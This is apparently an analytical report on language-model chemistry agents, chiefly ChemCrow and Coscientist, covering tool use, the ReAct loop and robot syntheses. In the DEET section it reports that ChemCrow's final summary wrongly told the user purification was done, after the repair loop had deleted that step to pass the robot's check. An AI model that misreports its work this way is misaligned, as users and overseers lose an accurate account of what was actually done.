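# Chemistry and laboratory agents: what language models can do with tools that they cannot do alone

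## How a language model is connected to chemistry tools

A chemistry agent is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, connected to chemistry software, scientific databases and sometimes laboratory robots. The model receives a request in ordinary English, chooses a program to run, and uses the result to choose the next step, until it has an answer or a finished experiment. Two systems made the idea widely known in 2023. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Coscientist as language models combined with web search, code execution and experimental automation, and ChemCrow as a language model connected to specialist chemical tools. Andrew White, one of ChemCrow's developers, had helped OpenAI test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. A separate group built Coscientist at about the same time.

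Both groups reported that GPT-4 with tools did things it could not do by itself. How far that holds depends on what each part of the system contributes, so this report names the parts separately. The *bare model* is the language model answering from its training and the prompt alone. A *tool* is any program, database or instrument that the model can call and receive output from. The *scaffold* is the code and prompts that carry the model's requests to the tools and return the results. An *agent* is a model in a scaffold that chooses its own sequence of steps towards a goal. The *system* is everything a user interacts with: the model, scaffold, tools and safeguards. ChemCrow is a system, so its developers can change its abilities by replacing a tool with a better one, without changing GPT-4.

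### Why a text predictor gets exact operations wrong

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits) at a time. As *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) explains, the model turns the input into numbers, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, emits one, and repeats with that token added to the text. No step checks the answer. This does little harm in much of chemistry, since the most likely sentence about ethanol is usually true. It is more of a problem for exact operations, which have one right answer and a huge number of wrong ones that look just like it.

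Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) introduced ChemCrow in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. They gave two examples of tasks that GPT-4 could not do reliably: multiplying 12,345 by 98,765 and turning a systematic chemical name into a structure. Newer models do better, but the reasons GPT-4 failed are still instructive.

The product is 1,219,253,925. To get the fifth digit from the right by hand, one adds five small products (45, 32, 21, 12 and 5, which make 115), adds the 10 carried over from the columns to the right, gets 125, writes 5 and carries 12. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give a general rule that amounts to the following. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and call those of the two factors $a_i$ and $b_i$. Column $k$ has a total $t_k$; its last digit, $c_k$, goes into the answer, and whatever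 stands in front of that digit, $r_k$, is carried to the next column:

$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\,b_{k-i} = 10\,r_k + c_k, \qquad 0 \le c_k \le 9$$

Each digit of the answer depends, through the carry, on everything to its right. A model that writes the answer from left to right without intermediate steps must write the leading digits before it has produced any of the later digits that they depend on.

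Bran and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they attribute such failures to the models' core design, the prediction of the next token. Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) on four-digit multiplication in the ordinary way, and it got under 1% of products right. A network with six times as many layers did no better. They then trained the small network on examples with the working written out, gradually removed the working, and reached 100%. So the architecture can represent the calculation, but ordinary training fails to teach it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that putting a space between the digits raised a tiny model's accuracy from 1% to 89%. The same paper calls long multiplication brittle "even for frontier models", but the works it cites for this date from 2019 and 2025. Bai and colleagues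 also note that recent commercial models that get the products right may be calling a tool.

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) publishes rules for systematic names, which describe a molecule as a parent skeleton, with numbers, prefixes and suffixes for the groups attached to it. Software more often uses SMILES, a notation that writes the structure as a line of text, atom by atom. The acid in vinegar is *ethanoic acid* as a systematic name and `CC(=O)O` in SMILES. The SMILES string lists two carbons, a double-bonded oxygen on a branch in parentheses, and then another oxygen, with the hydrogens left implicit. Digits mark where a ring closes. A string with one wrong character often still describes a molecule, but a different one from the one intended.

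*BioMatrix* (2026) reports that GPT-4 converted 3.3% of systematic names to SMILES correctly, although 84.2% of the strings it wrote were chemically valid. Most of its errors were therefore valid strings for the wrong molecule, which a check for well-formed output would have passed.

Scores have risen considerably since then, and much of the rise comes from reasoning models, which write long intermediate working before they answer. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) asked models without tools to count the carbon atoms in a SMILES string. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 4%, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored between 70% and 92%. On the name-to-SMILES task, *Chem-R* (2025) reports 2% for GPT-4o and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, the same Oxford group (Runcie,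 Imrie and Deane, 2026) tested GPT-5 on molecules that entered a public database after the model's release. It scored 43.7% when converting names to SMILES, and 71.0% when it could answer with a plain list of atoms and bonds instead. A large part of the error therefore comes from writing SMILES rather than reading the name. The group ran GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, so it could probably score higher than 43.7%. *ChemInsight* (2026), which starts from common names, reports scores between 29.4% and 56.6% for current models.

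The conventional program for the job is OPSIN, which parses a systematic name by rule. Its developers reported 99.8% precision (the share of its structures that were right) and 98.7–99.2% recall (the share of all names it converted correctly), as quoted by Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) in *NISPO*. Recall is lower than precision because OPSIN mostly returns nothing when it fails, whereas a language model returns a plausible wrong molecule.

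### One request, step by step

The usual way to connect a language model to chemistry tools comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). An agent ordinarily has a set $A$ of actions it can take on the outside world. *ReAct* enlarges this set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is all of language. An action drawn from $L$ is called a *thought*. It adds text for the model to read at its next step, without affecting the outside world or returning any new information. The agents in *ReAct* alternated thoughts with outside actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and with observations, the text those actions returned. ChemCrow's version splits each outside action over two keywords, "Action" for the name of the tool and "Action Input" for its input.

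Suppose a user wants the molecular weight of caffeine. The scaffold has already put a list of tools in the prompt, giving each tool's name, a sentence on its use and the input it expects, along with an instruction to follow the keywords. ChemCrow's list includes Name2SMILES and SMILES2Weight, which are enough for this request.

The model first writes a thought, something like "I need the structure before I can get the weight". After the keyword "Action" it writes Name2SMILES, and after "Action Input" it writes caffeine. The scaffold then stops the text generation, reads those two lines and runs the program. The program looks up caffeine and returns `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C`, which the scaffold adds to the text after the keyword "Observation". The scaffold then sends the original request and all the text since then back to the model as its new prompt.

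In the second round, the model writes a thought that it now has the structure, names SMILES2Weight as the action and copies the string as the input. The program adds up the atomic weights of eight carbons, ten hydrogens, four nitrogens and two oxygens, and returns 194.19. (A program that counts only the most common isotope of each element returns 194.08. Both numbers are correct, so the tool's description should specify which one it computes.) In the third round, the model has nothing left to look up, so it gives a final answer of about 194.2 grams per mole.

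In this exchange, the model chose two programs, put them in the right order and copied 28 characters correctly, while the programs did all the computation. The model still contributed, but its part was fragile, because a single wrong character could have produced the precise weight of a different molecule.

Whether the loop improves answers depends on the task. Yao and colleagues tested it with Google's PaLM-540B. On questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the full loop scored 27.4% and reasoning without tools scored 29.4%. On checking factual claims, the loop scored 60.9% and reasoning without tools scored 56.3%. The best results on both tasks came from combining the two methods, switching to the second when the first result seemed uncertain. In a sample of answers sorted by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the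 failures with them. But faulty reasoning steps, including cases where the model repeated itself, accounted for 47% of failures with tools, up from 16% without them, and useless search results accounted for another 23%.

Researchers also disagree about why the format works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success in sequential tasks, such as a text-based household game, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resemble the task, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts and actions. If that is right, a sensible-looking thought in a chemistry agent's log is weak evidence that the model understood the problem, though other people can still check the tool call and the observation.

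### What a tool can add

In the caffeine example, the first tool supplied *information* by looking up the molecule's structure, which can't be worked out from the word "caffeine". Web search, literature search and chemical databases all supply information, and they are as reliable as their sources.

SMILES2Weight supplied an *exact calculation*, which gives the same correct output every time for the same input. OPSIN also performs an exact calculation, because a systematic name, unlike a common one, specifies the structure. Name2SMILES combines database lookup and calculation by querying two databases, then using OPSIN if neither returns a result.

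Another group of tools makes specialist predictions. Reaction prediction forecasts the product of a set of starting materials. Retrosynthesis works backwards from the desired molecule, through simpler ones, to materials a chemist can buy. The programs ChemCrow calls for these two jobs are themselves transformers, which treat a reaction as something like a translation between languages. They are far better at these jobs than a general model was in 2023, but they can be wrong. The scaffold returns their output under the same "Observation" keyword as a calculated molecular weight, so nothing marks it as a prediction unless the tool's description does.

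The last kind is *physical action*. A liquid handler is a robot that measures small volumes of liquid and moves them between containers. A cloud laboratory is operated remotely and runs experiments that customers submit as code. With either one, text written by a model can change something in the world, use up materials and produce a measurement that was not in any database. King reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for automation that also chooses the next experiment from the results of the last, so a robot that only carries out a model's instructions does not qualify.

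A language model can also write the chemistry tool itself. GPT-5, working without tools, wrote a correct systematic name for a given structure 43.5% of the time. Runcie and colleagues then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the newer GPT-5.5, write a naming program called NISPO. After 40 days, NISPO produced names that OPSIN could turn back into the original structure for 98.1% of 103 million molecules. The agent had the IUPAC rule book and OPSIN's source code to work from, and a researcher set its goals and intervened when it got stuck. Many of the names are valid but not the preferred ones.

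### Model, tools, both or neither

To find out what the combination adds, one would run the same tasks four ways and score each.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the model** | $S_{\text{neither}}$: a person with no special help | $S_{\text{tools}}$: a person, or a fixed script, running the tools |
| **With the model** | $S_{\text{model}}$: the bare model | $S_{\text{both}}$: the agent |

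*Capability multiplication* is a gain that neither part gives alone:

$$G = S_{\text{both}} - \max(S_{\text{model}},\, S_{\text{tools}}) > 0$$

In the strict sense of the term, $G$ must also grow when a stronger model takes the weaker one's place. (Percentage scores make this hard to see near the top, where no room for growth remains.)

Converting systematic names fails the test. GPT-4 alone scored about 3% and OPSIN alone about 99%. An agent that passes the name to OPSIN should also score about 99%, so $G$ is roughly zero. Using GPT-5 instead raises the model's score without tools to about 44% but leaves $G$ unchanged. These numbers come from different sets of molecules, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter. The tool has replaced the model at this task. A study that compared only GPT-4 alone with the agent would report an increase from 3% to 99%, which a reader could easily mistake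 for a new ability of the combination.

It is more plausible that a language model and its tools multiply each other's abilities when a task needs several tools and the choice of the next one depends on what the last one returned. A fixed script stops at the first result its programmer did not foresee, and a model without tools has no results to respond to.

The "tools alone" cell is nonetheless the one most often missing, because tools need an operator. Filling it means recruiting people or writing a script, and then defending that choice, whereas a bare-model score takes only one more run with the tools switched off. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in the journal version of the ChemCrow paper that a person with access to the tools could have used them one at a time for the robotic syntheses, "with likely the same result", but they did not test this. If they are right, the agent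 saved a trained chemist time and effort but made no new chemistry possible. For someone who could not have used the software, $S_{\text{tools}}$ is much lower, and the same agent with the same tools would show a large gain.

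## ChemCrow: eighteen tools and a remote synthesis robot

*ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to 13 tools. Bran and colleagues reported 18 in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2024, including one that could start a synthesis on an IBM Research robot. Their methods section describes 19, and the software printed "Successfully loaded 19 tools" at the start of one run. They built the scaffold with LangChain, an open-source framework for connecting language models to other programs, and set GPT-4 to choose each token with very little randomness.

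The group also published records of individual runs in *chemcrow-runs*, a repository on ur-whitelab, the GitHub account of Andrew White's laboratory at the University of Rochester. These logs contain the agent's thoughts, tool calls and observations. They also show where a person typed something, which matters for the article's claims about autonomy.

### What the tools do

Most of the tools are small programs that do one job each.

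| Group | Tool | What it returns | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | WebSearch | Text from the first page of Google results | Lookup |
| | LitSearch | An answer drawn from scientific papers, with references | Trained models |
| | Python REPL | The output of code that GPT-4 writes | Calculation |
| | Human | The user's reply to a question | A person |
| Molecule | Name2SMILES | The structure for a name | Databases, then OPSIN |
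| | Name2CAS | The molecule's number in a standard registry | Database |
| | SMILES2Price | The lowest price on the market | Database |
| | PatentCheck | Whether a patent covers the molecule | Compressed database |
| | Similarity | A score from 0 to 1 for two molecules | Calculation |
| | FuncGroups | The functional groups in a structure | Calculation |
| | SMILES2Weight | The molecular weight | Calculation |
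| | ModifyMol | A close relative of the molecule | 50 reaction rules, or an outside service |
| Reaction | NameRXN | The name and class of a reaction | Database of several hundred reactions |
| | ReactionPredict | The likely product | Trained model |
| | ReactionPlanner | A route to the molecule and a procedure | Trained models and a search algorithm |
| | ReactionExecute | A message that the synthesis has run | Planner, language model and robot |

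Three more tools check for hazardous substances, and the version of ChemCrow on PyPI, the public index of Python software, omits some tools.

A lookup goes wrong when the entry is missing or mistaken. PatentCheck has an extra source of error, because it holds its list of patented molecules in a *Bloom filter*, a long row of $m$ bits that all start at 0. To add a molecule, the program computes $k$ positions from the molecule's text string and sets those bits to 1. To check a molecule, it looks at that molecule's $k$ positions. If any of them is 0, the molecule is not on the list. If all of them are 1, the molecule is probably on the list, but other molecules may have set those bits between them. With $n$ molecules stored, the chance of such a false alarm is about

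$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^{k}$$

"No patent" is therefore a firm answer, as far as the list goes, while "patented" is occasionally wrong.

Similarity breaks each molecule into the small fragments around its atoms and compares the two sets of fragments, $A$ and $B$, with the Tanimoto measure:

$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score is the number of distinct fragments the two molecules share, divided by the number of distinct fragments found in either. The calculation is exact, but two molecules with a high score can still behave very differently in a reaction or in the body.

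The robot work depends mostly on ReactionPlanner, which runs in several stages on IBM's trained models. A retrosynthesis model proposes reactions, and a search algorithm joins them into a complete route. Another model turns each reaction into a list of laboratory actions, and a language model rewrites the list in English. An error at any stage passes to the next. Bran and colleagues call IBM's reaction predictions "highly accurate" but give no error rate.

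One of the logs shows how a prediction can mislead the agent without anything looking wrong. The user asked for the boiling point of the product of isoamyl acetate, which smells of bananas, and ethanol. When these two react they exchange parts and give two products, isoamyl alcohol and ethyl acetate. ReactionPredict returned only the alcohol. GPT-4 looked up its registry number, searched for its boiling point and answered 130 °C, without mentioning ethyl acetate, which boils at 77 °C. Every step after the prediction was correct. (The question had also assumed a single product, so the user would have had no reason to doubt the answer.)

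### From "an insect repellent" to DEET

ChemCrow's best-known run began with the request "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent." GPT-4 searched the web for a common insect repellent and found DEET, the active ingredient in many commercial sprays. This fact was almost certainly in GPT-4's training data, but Bran and colleagues had instructed the agent to prefer tools to its own knowledge. Name2SMILES then converted the name to `CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1`, and GPT-4 passed that string to the planner.

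IBM's software found 16 routes, selected one and returned a procedure with a single reaction between two simple ingredients. The procedure contained two errors that a chemist would probably have noticed. It called the product "DETA" instead of DEET, and it gave the yield as 500 mg, although the stated amount of the main ingredient could produce at most 96 mg. GPT-4 mentioned neither error in its next thought. A safety tool returned no warning, and GPT-4 called ReactionExecute.

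ReactionExecute takes only the molecule's structure, not the procedure that GPT-4 has just read, and requests a new plan from IBM's software. The robot could not perform the purification step in this plan, so the tool deleted the step and resubmitted the rest. The program then prompted for confirmation before launching the reaction, and a person typed "yes". The robot added the two ingredients, stirred them, concentrated the mixture and stored it.

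ChemCrow's final message to the user wrongly listed purification among the completed steps. ReactionExecute repairs the procedure internally, and it returned only "Synthesis procedure completed!" to GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore summarised the only procedure in its prompt, the earlier version that still included purification. A user who relied on the summary would have believed that the stored DEET was purer than it was.

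### Repairing instructions that the robot rejects

The robot, RoboRXN, receives its work over the internet as a list of actions such as "add", "stir" and "concentrate". Its software checks each list before running it. The procedures that IBM's model predicts do not always pass, and Bran and colleagues give "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action" as typical complaints. Ordinarily a chemist would edit the list and submit it again. In ChemCrow a language model does the editing. In outline, ReactionExecute works like this:

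```
plan = planner(target)
problems = robot.check(plan)
advice = none

while problems:
    if problems need outside help:
        advice = ask_user()
    plan = language_model.correct(plan, problems, advice)
    problems = robot.check(plan)

if user_confirms():
    robot.run(plan)
```

A language model suits this job because the error messages arrive as short text, and a fixed script would need a rule for each kind. But the corrections in the logs are simple ones that delete a step, rename an ingredient or add more solvent. A programmer could have written rules for these three once they had come up, and nobody compared the loop with such a script.

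According to the article, the loop continues until the procedure is valid, "thereby removing the need for human intervention". But a person did intervene in the log that ur-whitelab published for Takemoto's catalyst, another compound the robot made. The robot's software did not recognise an ingredient, and the program stopped for help. The user typed a general rule that, if the robot could not find an ingredient, the language model should add the name of the solvent in brackets and give the amount in millilitres. The robot evidently held the ingredient as a solution, under a slightly different name. The model applied the rule to that ingredient and then, without further input, to a second one. It also raised the amount of solvent to the robot's minimum volume, after which the procedure passed.

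A script with no rule for unknown ingredients would have done worse, but ChemCrow still fell short of full autonomy. It lacked information about how this laboratory labels its bottles. A stronger model could perhaps have inferred this from a list of the robot's stock, but ChemCrow had no tool that returned one.

Passing the check means only that the robot can carry out the steps. In the DEET run, the language model removed an error by deleting purification. The list then passed, even though the change made the product less pure, because the robot's software could not distinguish this edit from a harmless one.

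ReactionExecute requires the user's permission once, after the instructions are corrected and just before the robot starts. Nothing physical has happened by then, so a refusal wastes only the planning time. But in both robot logs, the request appears without a printout of the final instructions, so the user sees the individual corrections and must approve the rest unseen. Users can add further stops through ChemCrow's Human tool by telling the agent to ask before any step, such as continuing a data analysis.

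### What the robot made

Besides DEET, the robot made three thiourea organocatalysts, which are small, metal-free organic molecules that speed up a reaction. All three were already in the literature and are named after the chemists Schreiner, Takemoto and Ricci. One request let the agent choose any thiourea catalyst that accelerates the Diels–Alder reaction, a standard way to join two molecules into a ring. This is harder than making a named molecule, because the agent has to find a suitable compound before it can plan the synthesis.

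In their supplement, Bran and colleagues report that they identified the four products by mass spectrometry, which measures the mass of charged molecules. DEET should appear at 192 and appeared at 192.14, and the values for the three catalysts were equally close. This is good evidence that the intended compounds formed, particularly as the ingredients were known and the reactions are reliable. But mass alone cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image, and Takemoto's and Ricci's catalysts have a specific handedness that matters to their use. Bran and colleagues give no yields for the four syntheses, and they took their samples from the reaction mixtures or, for DEET, from an extract. They do not report trying any of the three catalysts in a reaction.

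The DEET experiment in the supplement also differs from the one in the log. In the log, the procedure includes 24 hours of stirring, after which the robot concentrates the mixture. In the supplement, the stirring lasts one hour, in a solvent that does not appear in the log, and is followed by an extraction with water. Either the measured DEET came from another run, or someone changed the procedure. Bran and colleagues do not explain which, so the published log may not show how the agent got its reported result.

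The laboratory staff also did a good deal of preparation beforehand. Most of the catalyst ingredients were already available as solutions of known concentration. The one solid went into the reactor inside a glass ampoule, which broke when the pressure rose. A chemist using the same robot would need the same preparation, so this doesn't weaken the demonstration. But "autonomously" in the article's abstract refers only to the steps from the request to the list of robot actions, and to the robot's own operation.

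### A new chromophore

The remaining physical result is the only one that involved a new molecule, a chromophore. Chromophores absorb light at particular wavelengths, and Bran and colleagues wanted one that absorbs most strongly at 369 nanometres, in the ultraviolet just outside the visible range.

They gave ChemCrow a dataset of 20,247 combinations of chromophore and solvent, with measured properties, and told it to train a model. Using its Python tool, the agent loaded and cleaned the data and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It then tested the forest and reported its root-mean-square error,

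$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\lambda}_i - \lambda_i\right)^2}$$

where $\hat{\lambda}_i$ is the predicted and $\lambda_i$ the measured wavelength for the $i$-th test case. The result was 37 nm.

A separate process generated the candidates by applying 50 standard reaction rules to the precursors available in IBM's laboratory. It discarded every product already in patents or in PubChem, a large public database, and kept only those that IBM's planner could trace back to the laboratory's stock. That left 35 molecules. The supplement doesn't credit this process to ChemCrow, and researchers seem to have prepared the pool for it. ChemCrow suggested one molecule, which chemists then made in two steps, apparently by hand, using round-bottomed flasks and column purification instead of the robot's steel reactor. They confirmed its structure by nuclear magnetic resonance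 as well as by mass, so the evidence for its identity is stronger than for the robot's products. The molecule absorbed most strongly at 336 nm.

People supplied the data, the target, the instruction to train a model, and probably the list of candidates. ChemCrow wrote and ran the data analysis and chose a candidate, which people then synthesized.

Bran and colleagues describe the result as "approximately the desired property". The miss of 33 nm is consistent with the forest's typical error of 37 nm, but it doesn't show whether the forest helped. The three most similar molecules in the training data had Tanimoto scores between 0.373 and 0.385, so the new molecule was not a close copy of any of them. They absorbed at 347, 351 and 415 nm. Simply averaging those values gives 371 nm, which would also have suggested the molecule for a target of 369 nm and been wrong by about the same amount. Testing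 whether the forest's ranking was useful would require making several of the 35 candidates, including some that it ranked low, but Bran and colleagues made only one.

The molecule was novel because known products had been filtered out. Anyone can get a list of new molecules this way by combining stock chemicals by rule, but most of them will be of no interest. ChemCrow had to pick one with the right property, and the evidence that it did is a single measurement.

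### Which part of the system did the work

For the four robot syntheses, IBM's existing software and hardware supplied nearly all the chemistry: the starting materials, the reaction, the procedure and the execution. The targets were also easy to make. Each took one reaction, and the three catalysts came from the same reaction, with the same partner and three different amines. For DEET, expert graders preferred the plan GPT-4 wrote without tools to ChemCrow's. Bran and colleagues write in the supplement that it would be "unreasonable" to expect ChemCrow to outperform the retrosynthesis tools it uses.

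GPT-4 turned a vague request into a specific molecule, chose the tools and their order, and copied structures from one tool to the next without error. This was useful in 2023 because the chemistry programs came from different developers and took time to learn, and many chemists lacked the computing skills to combine them. With ChemCrow, a chemist could skip that work and start the robot with a single sentence of English. The strongest case for ChemCrow being more than a convenience is the repair loop, because the planner's output was sometimes unusable without it and GPT-4 alone had no robot to instruct. Even so, a chemist could have made the edits by hand in a few minutes.

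The same separation helps to explain ChemCrow's errors, since some occurred when every tool had worked. Bran and colleagues tested the agent's repeatability by running one task five times. The task was to give the products formed from the same starting material with two different catalysts, and to explain the difference. ChemCrow obtained the right structures in all five runs. In two of them, GPT-4 misread the second structure, `CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1`, as an alkene, a molecule with a carbon–carbon double bond outside the ring. The two carbons at the start of the string have no "=" between them, so the bond is single. GPT-4 then gave a fluent but wrong explanation of why the catalyst produces an alkene.

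In the preprint, Bran and colleagues describe a similar failure with prices. They asked whether it was cheaper to make atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, or to buy it. The price tool returned 9, 63 and 19 dollars for packs of the three reagents, and 6 dollars for one milligram of the drug. The calculator correctly added the reagent prices to get 91 dollars. GPT-4 then compared 91 with 6 and concluded that buying was cheaper, although the 91 dollars paid for hundreds of milligrams of the main ingredient. At 6 dollars a milligram, the 500 mg in the planner's procedure would have cost 3,000 dollars. Bran and colleagues blame a lack of suitable tools. A tool for comparing equal amounts would have prevented the mistake, but GPT-4 already had a calculator and all the numbers it needed to see that the comparison made no sense.

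It is hard to put a rate on any of this, because few runs are public. Bran and colleagues report four successful syntheses without saying how many they attempted, and the robot folder in the published records holds logs for two. Suppose that they attempted exactly four. A system that succeeds 47% of the time will succeed four times in a row about once in twenty tries:

$$0.47^4 \approx 0.05$$

Four successes out of four are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a system that fails about half the time. The calculation also treats the four tests as independent, which overstates the evidence because three of them were the same reaction.

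## Coscientist: reading manuals, writing robot code and running reactions

ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a separate program for almost every chemical job. Coscientist, from a group at Carnegie Mellon University, gave GPT-4 four general commands: search the web, run Python code, search a manual and run an experiment. In Coscientist, GPT-4 had to get its chemical knowledge from web pages and its training, and to write the code that operated the laboratory equipment.

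Gabriel Gomes, who leads the group, feared that his colleagues in chemistry and biology would not use the $50 million cloud laboratory his university was building, which users would control through code. He recalled this in March 2026 in Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*. Four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the preprint *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described a working system. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), a longer account published in *Nature* that December, introduced the name Coscientist. Its additional author, Ben Kline, works at Emerald Cloud Lab, the company that ran one of the experiments.

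### A planner and four commands

The system centres on the *Planner*, a copy of GPT-4 that receives the user's request and writes one of the four commands in capital letters. Each command runs a module, and the loop is the same as ChemCrow's, except that the scaffold returns each output as a user message. A log therefore looks like a conversation, although software wrote most of the "user" messages.

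| Command | What the module does | What the Planner gets back |
|---|---|---|
| GOOGLE | A second language model writes search queries, opens web pages and condenses them | A short answer |
| PYTHON | Runs the Planner's code in an isolated container, with no language model involved | The output, or an error message |
| DOCUMENTATION | Finds the relevant parts of an equipment manual and summarises them if necessary | Function names, parameters and examples |
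| EXPERIMENT | Sends code to the equipment, or prints a procedure for a person to follow | Data, or an error message |

In the preprint, the Planner's standing instructions are to reason about its actions, search the internet, calculate all quantities and then perform the reaction. They also include a note that fully understanding a request takes at least ten steps on average.

The web module takes Google's first ten results, drops any PDFs and passes a summary to the Planner. The Planner never receives the pages themselves, so it cannot detect mistakes in the summary. The PDF filter probably removes much of the scientific literature. The group found that about half the pages retrieved for the cross-coupling experiments came from Wikipedia, although journals of the American Chemical Society and the Royal Society of Chemistry were also among the five most frequent sources.

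ChemCrow called a fixed program to get a molecular weight, whereas Coscientist writes a new program for each calculation, which is more flexible but gives more chances for error. In one run in the preprint, the Planner's code imported SymPy, a Python package for algebra that the container did not have. After receiving the error message, the Planner rewrote the calculation in plain Python. The new version ran but returned nothing, because it ended with the value and no print command, which displays a result only in an interactive session. The Planner then added a print command and got the result. Boiko and colleagues call this ability to correct its own code the system's most remarkable reasoning capability. But it depends on some sign that the code has failed, and a program that divides by the wrong molecular weight will run without an error message.

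### Finding the right page of a manual

The group's main robot was the OT-2, a liquid handler from the company Opentrons that runs Python programs. Its manual was too long to include in every prompt, since the standard version of GPT-4 could then read only 8,192 tokens at once. The group put the "Getting Started" page in the Planner's instructions and made the rest searchable:

1. Before any request arrives, a program sends each of the manual's 14 sections to *ada*, an OpenAI model that turns a text into an *embedding*. An embedding is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
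2. The Planner writes DOCUMENTATION and a question, such as how to heat and shake a plate. The program turns the question into an embedding too.
3. The program measures the distance from the question's embedding to that of each section and ranks the sections from nearest to farthest.
4. It returns as many of the nearest sections as fit into 7,800 tokens.
5. The Planner writes its code using the names and parameters in those sections.

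The third step is simple geometry. Ada scales every embedding to length 1, so for a question $q$ and a section $d_i$,

$$\lVert q - d_i \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,(q \cdot d_i)$$

The nearest section is therefore the one with the largest dot product, which takes one multiplication per number in the list. If the ranked sections contain $n_1, n_2, \dots$ tokens, the program passes on the first $m$ of them, where $m$ is the largest number that satisfies

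$$n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m \le 7800$$

A keyword index would find only sections that contain the words of the question. Embeddings also match synonyms, so a question about warming a plate can lead to a section that only mentions heating. But an embedding search always returns the closest section, even if the manual has no answer, so the Planner has to detect when that section is irrelevant.

GPT-4's training data probably included much of the Opentrons manual, so correct code for an ordinary pipetting job is weak evidence that the search helped. Boiko and colleagues acknowledge this in the preprint. Their test with the heater–shaker, a module that warms and shakes a plate, was better because Opentrons released the module after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

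When Coscientist first wrote code for the heater–shaker, it used the wrong method name. (The preprint says it was the module name.) It then searched the manual, replaced the name and ran the code successfully, with no prompting from a person. This is close to a tool ablation, because the same model failed at the same line of code without the manual and succeeded with it. But it is a single case, and Boiko and colleagues do not report how often the Planner failed without the manual or recovered with it.

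The example is still informative because nobody can work out the name of a software method by reasoning. Its developers could have chosen several names, so even a more capable model would have had to guess without the manual. Later models have probably seen the heater–shaker's manual in training and no longer need to look it up, but like GPT-4, they will need the manuals for products released after their own training data ends.

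### Running an experiment in a cloud laboratory

Emerald Cloud Lab's customers describe experiments in the company's own programming language, the Symbolic Lab Language. According to Boiko and colleagues, GPT-4 did not know this language at all. The researchers divided the problem into choosing a function, finding a sample and writing the code.

To test whether GPT-4 could choose suitable functions, the researchers gave it Emerald's guide, which briefly describes every experiment function, and asked which ones suited a request in plain English. The prompt included the whole guide, so this tested the model alone with a long prompt. The preprint reports that GPT-4 identified the right functions in all cases, but the published answers suggest a lenient standard. For analysing "a complex mixture to see what is in it", GPT-4 listed 16 functions, ranging from gel electrophoresis to X-ray diffraction.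 For finding molecular formulas, it included a function that returns the settings for liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry, but left out the function that performs the measurement. A chemist would find such a list useful, but someone would still have to choose from it.

Coscientist received Emerald's catalogue of 1,110 stock samples, whereas ChemCrow had no such list for its robot. Given a search term such as "acetonitrile", Coscientist returned all the relevant entries, though a plain text search might have done nearly as well.

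The coding test used high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), in which a pump pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column. Different substances leave the column at different times, and a detector records each one as a peak. A separate copy of GPT-4 summarized the manual entry for the function `ExperimentHPLC`, keeping the code syntax intact. From this summary the Planner wrote a command to measure a standard sample of caffeine, and the code ran at Emerald. The command had to name the sample and equipment exactly as the language defines them, so the success shows that GPT-4 could write working code in an unfamiliar language from its documentation alone. The test is weaker evidence of GPT-4's knowledge of chromatography, because Emerald's software chose the column, the liquids and how their proportions changed during the run.

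The instrument also injected an air bubble along with the caffeine. The code was correct, so the Planner received no error message, and a person discovered the bubble by looking at the results. Boiko and colleagues conclude that cloud laboratories need automatic quality control.

Kline later worked on exactly that problem. With a different group at Carnegie Mellon, Gusev, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory*, trained a neural network to recognise air bubbles from the pressure in the pump. Bubbles can shift a peak, distort it or remove it. The group started from about 25,000 past runs and had an expert label the doubtful ones over three rounds. On 967 new runs, the network was right 96% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.92, where

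$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of bubbles it detected, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of bubbles it missed. An accuracy of 96% means about 39 errors, which together with the F1 score gives about 220 bubbles detected. Roughly a quarter of those runs must therefore have had air in them, although the group had initially estimated around 1%. The bubble in Coscientist's run was probably not a rare accident. Gusev and colleagues add that more than 90% of the time the bubbles don't appreciably affect the result, at least on the standard samples that Emerald uses to check its instruments.

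Emerald now runs the detector on new data as they arrive. An agent that received the detector's output could repeat a bad run, which Coscientist had no reason to do in 2023.

### Drawing on plates and identifying colours

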